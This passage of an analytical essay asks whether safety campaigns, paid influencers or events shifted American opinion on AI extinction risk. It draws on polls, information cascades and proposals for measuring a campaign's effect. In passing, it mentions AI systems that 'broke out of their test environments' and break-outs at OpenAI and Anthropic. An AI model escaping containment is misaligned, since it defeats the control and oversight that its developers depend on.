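Undisclosed payment is the easiest of these to recognise, and the best evidence of it so far concerns the industry's side. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, also by Johnston, traced thousands of pro-Nvidia posts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. If the tracing is right, the accounts were coordinated, since hundreds of fake identities would not argue for the same chip exports by accident. But this does not show who ordered the work or whether Nvidia paid for it.

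Six days later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that defended chip sales or attacked "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment. The campaigns apparently ran through Urban Legend, a company that hires influencers. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, called the payments alleged.

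One of the influencers labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That label is direct evidence about only one post. Model Republic reported that the other campaigns had "connections" to Innovation Council Action, but that term needs as much explanation as "EA-linked". Urban Legend's invoices would show who paid for those campaigns.

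## Did anyone actually shift the Overton window on AI risk?

The Overton window on AI risk has moved since 2023, but nobody has shown that a campaign moved it. Politicians could already talk about the danger then, but they can now safely demand more. In 2023 Rishi Sunak warned that humanity might lose control of AI, and Chuck Schumer asked a Senate forum how likely doomsday was, but neither proposed to stop anything. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development, and more than 70 British parliamentarians wanted to ban superintelligence.

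MIRI announced in 2024 that it wanted to shatter the Overton window, before the change occurred. That timing is as consistent with a successful campaign as with one that achieved nothing while AI systems grew more capable and broke out of their test environments.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Other researchers had left AI companies with warnings before Jacob Coxon, but far fewer people noticed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, compares the reach of their posts on X. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon passed 100 million within days.

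These numbers are rough, because one person can account for several views and Sharma's figure covers only two days. Still, counting problems don't explain a gap that large. The order of the figures also weakens the case for crediting years of patient campaigning, since Sharma had a smaller audience than Leike even though the campaigners had by then gained money, staff and a popular book. But three posts by three people are too few to support a strong conclusion about this.

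Lichtenberg uses "Overton window" in his own voice to describe opinion, and writes that it is "more open than ever". He uses none of the other four terms. His main explanation is anger about data centres. Gallup and two other opinion trackers found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction that summer.

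Someone angry about a nearby data centre has good reason to share a post accusing AI companies of recklessness, whether or not they expect extinction. The anger therefore explains the size of Coxon's audience better than it explains what the audience believed. It also had little to do with the safety groups' main message. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reported that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

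Coxon also had support that earlier leavers lacked. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and a colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". All of them could point to that summer's break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic as a recent example.

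Lichtenberg's second explanation is less flattering to the public. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often too. The related idea of an information cascade explains how this can happen among sensible people. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether AI is dangerous, and each hint is right 70 percent of the time. People announce their views one after another. If the first two follow their hints and both say "dangerous", a third person with the opposite hint should agree with them, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after that. A million people can agree because of two hints, and there is a 9 percent chance that any two hints are both wrong.

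A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views make him neither more nor less credible than Sharma, despite what critics who speak of mass hysteria imply. A campaign could try to start a cascade on purpose, but Lichtenberg notes that the trigger is often nearly arbitrary, such as the hour of a post or which accounts shared it first.

### What Americans say about extinction

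Polls are a better guide to belief than views on X, if the wording stays the same. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and asked another 1,989 adults the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 that also asked about this possibility.

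The 2026 surveys used different questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

| When | Source | What respondents said | Share |
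|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| Nov.–Dec. 2024 | MarketingProfs | The same | 36% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
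| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27 and 63 percent figures come from differently worded questions, so the rise doesn't show that fear surged over the summer. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction would say no to "likely" and yes to "at least a moderate risk". Politico's 63 percent combines 17 percent who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20 percent who saw a significant risk and 26 percent who saw a moderate one. In the same poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue.

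In April 2023, before MIRI had a communications plan, nearly half of Americans were already worried about AI causing human extinction. Concern then fell for at least a year and a half while the groups campaigned. So this fear was never outside ordinary opinion, although many politicians treated it as if it were.

People also agree rather easily that something might end the world. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 62 percent for an act of God and 25 percent for an alien invasion. A politician can learn little from such answers about how anyone will vote. In the survey that Jain reported, only 6 percent of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

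The clearest change since 2023 is among liberals. The share who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The split seems to be recent. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the two parties were almost equally likely in June 2025 to be more concerned than excited about AI. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*.

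Safety groups had sought support from both parties, so a campaign that worked as intended should have changed conservatives' views too. A simpler explanation is that voters followed their party leaders. President Trump called the risk a hoax, which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents. Polls that used the same question in the weeks before and after his posts could test this.

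Beatrice Nolan and Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited Politico's 63 percent. A single poll can't show growth, and Politico's pollster was already polling the day before Trump's first posts. Quinnipiac's polls offer a better comparison, although they ask about daily life, not extinction. In April 2025, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By September 2026 the figure was 53 percent, but it had hardly changed since March, so most of the rise came before Coxon joined Anthropic.

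The public also wants milder measures than the campaigners do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. More people feared humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 percent), though MIRI would have emphasized the second. None of the five terms appears in The Express Tribune's report, or in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the other news reports on these polls.

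### Does the money explain American pessimism?

David Sacks thought he had evidence that donors had changed American opinion. Roytburg reported that Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

The comparison leaves out every other country. Sacks's figures match those in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which took them from an international Ipsos survey. In the same survey, Canada scored 40 percent and the Netherlands 36. If American donors had caused American pessimism, Canadians and the Dutch should have been noticeably more optimistic. The trend also weakens Sacks's argument, because the American figure had risen by four points since 2022, while the safety groups were expanding.

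China's enthusiasm for AI needs explaining as much as America's doubts do. The Chinese government promotes AI and controls the press, and Ipsos cautions that its online respondents in China are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. People there may also have benefited more from recent technology. Because the two countries differ in so many ways, the 44-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

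Americans' complaints about AI also differ from the donors'. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported an April Fox News poll in which 63 percent of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56 percent thought it hurt job creation. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was self-driving trucks. When he turned to the larger danger, he brought up *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, before effective altruism existed.

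Sacks could point out that the same donors also pay, through the Tarbell Center, for journalism about jobs and other present harms, but Tarbell had only seven fellows in 2024, the year of the Ipsos survey. To support the claim, he would need to show that people who saw more of the donor-funded material became more pessimistic than similar people who saw less.

Advocates' own research suggests that the money had done little to make people fear extinction from AI by late 2025. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They reported that concern about losing control of AI had stayed near 60 percent in polls, and that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of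 a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

They had an interest in this result, since they were arguing for a change of message. They predicted that most people would dismiss talk of death because it frightens them, but ten months later Coxon's "gambling with our lives" reached more people than any earlier warning. Their argument could still be right, because looking at a post is much easier than joining a campaign.

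### Can anyone steer the window?

Some people in the AI safety movement doubt that anyone did. In an online debate in 2026, one sceptic accepted that the Overton window describes something real, but compared it to the stock market, where prices move but very few people can profit by predicting them. A campaigner who wants to shift opinion indirectly has to guess how each audience will take a statement, how opponents and reporters will recast it, and how everyone will respond in turn, with errors growing at every step. People overrate their skill at this because they remember the campaigns that worked and nobody records the ones that failed.

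The sceptic's main example was "Defund the police". Some activists in 2020 hoped that an extreme slogan would make modest reforms look moderate. Republicans linked the slogan to as many Democrats as they could, and moderate Democrats spent two years disavowing it, though most had never supported the idea.

AI safety was another example. For years, many effective altruists said "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, to stay respectable. Then ChatGPT arrived, well-known outsiders began to talk about extinction without any preparation, and the careful groups found that their public position was weaker than their private beliefs. On this account, ChatGPT shifted the Overton window, and the years of strategy had mostly changed the strategists themselves. The sceptic conceded that the patient work had probably earned some credibility, and that this account was itself a neat story told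 after the event.

The sceptic also recalled being in the room repeatedly when senior effective altruists talked about shifting the Overton window on AI risk. A critic could fairly cite this as testimony that the aim existed, but it would be odd to cite it as evidence of success, because the sceptic brought it up to complain that the strategy had failed.

One reader objected that nobody can cleanly separate strategic speech from plain speech, since even looking for a clear metaphor is strategic in a harmless sense. Someone who sincerely wants to defund the police will consider the slogan honest, while opponents will consider it a tactic, so an argument about tactics usually turns out to be an argument about policing. Another reader remarked that people tend to think their own side can hardly influence opinion while the other side does it constantly, which describes both the safety groups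 and Sacks fairly well.

The sceptic's case is strong against plans that depend on saying something other than what you think, but weaker against MIRI and ControlAI, which tell people directly what they fear. The sceptic allowed that strategy can work when the audience is well defined, the chain of causes is short and the results come quickly. ControlAI's briefings fit those conditions, since the group meets one lawmaker at a time and soon learns whether the lawmaker will sign.

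### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Experiments give some support to the idea that radical tactics make moderates look reasonable. In 2022, the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with more than 2,700 participants, about the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, which was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

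MIRI has a radical agenda but does not use radical tactics. If the experimental result carries over to AI, MIRI's demands would do little to make a modest reporting law look attractive, but they would not discredit it either. The experiments therefore do not support the incrementalists' fear that talk of air strikes on data centres would discredit other advocates.

Violence would be a poor way to get the benefit. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading about extreme protests such as blocking a highway. Both sets of experiments measured what strangers felt right after reading a short description. A senator's adviser who has dealt with the same groups for three years may react differently.

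### How to measure a campaign's effect

We know little about who moved opinion, partly because pollsters keep changing their questions. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception, because it asked about 1,300 Americans the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third round would show how far opinion moved after September, but not why.

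To find out why, researchers need people whom the campaign did not reach. A group could run its advertisements only in randomly chosen cities. Suppose that concern about extinction rises from 40 to 55 percent in those cities and from 40 to 52 percent in the rest. The campaign would account for 3 of the 15 points, and the news and everything else for the other 12. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 4,000 respondents in each group, about twice as many as Politico's pollster questioned in total. The pollsters should also go back some weeks later, because the message tests that safety groups have published mostly measure what people think within minutes of seeing a message.

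Lawmakers are easier to study than the public. ControlAI counts over 125 British lawmakers as supporters, but it can't say how many would have spoken up anyway. It could brief willing lawmakers in random order and compare what the early and late groups say in Parliament before the late group is briefed. Neither ControlAI nor its critics appear to have tried this.

For politicians who have already changed position, the best evidence of why is in their offices' diaries and emails. If Cruz's staff first wrote about extinction after meeting a campaigner in the spring, the campaigner has a fair claim to some credit. If they first wrote about it on the morning after Coxon's post, the credit belongs to Coxon, or to whatever brought the post so many readers.
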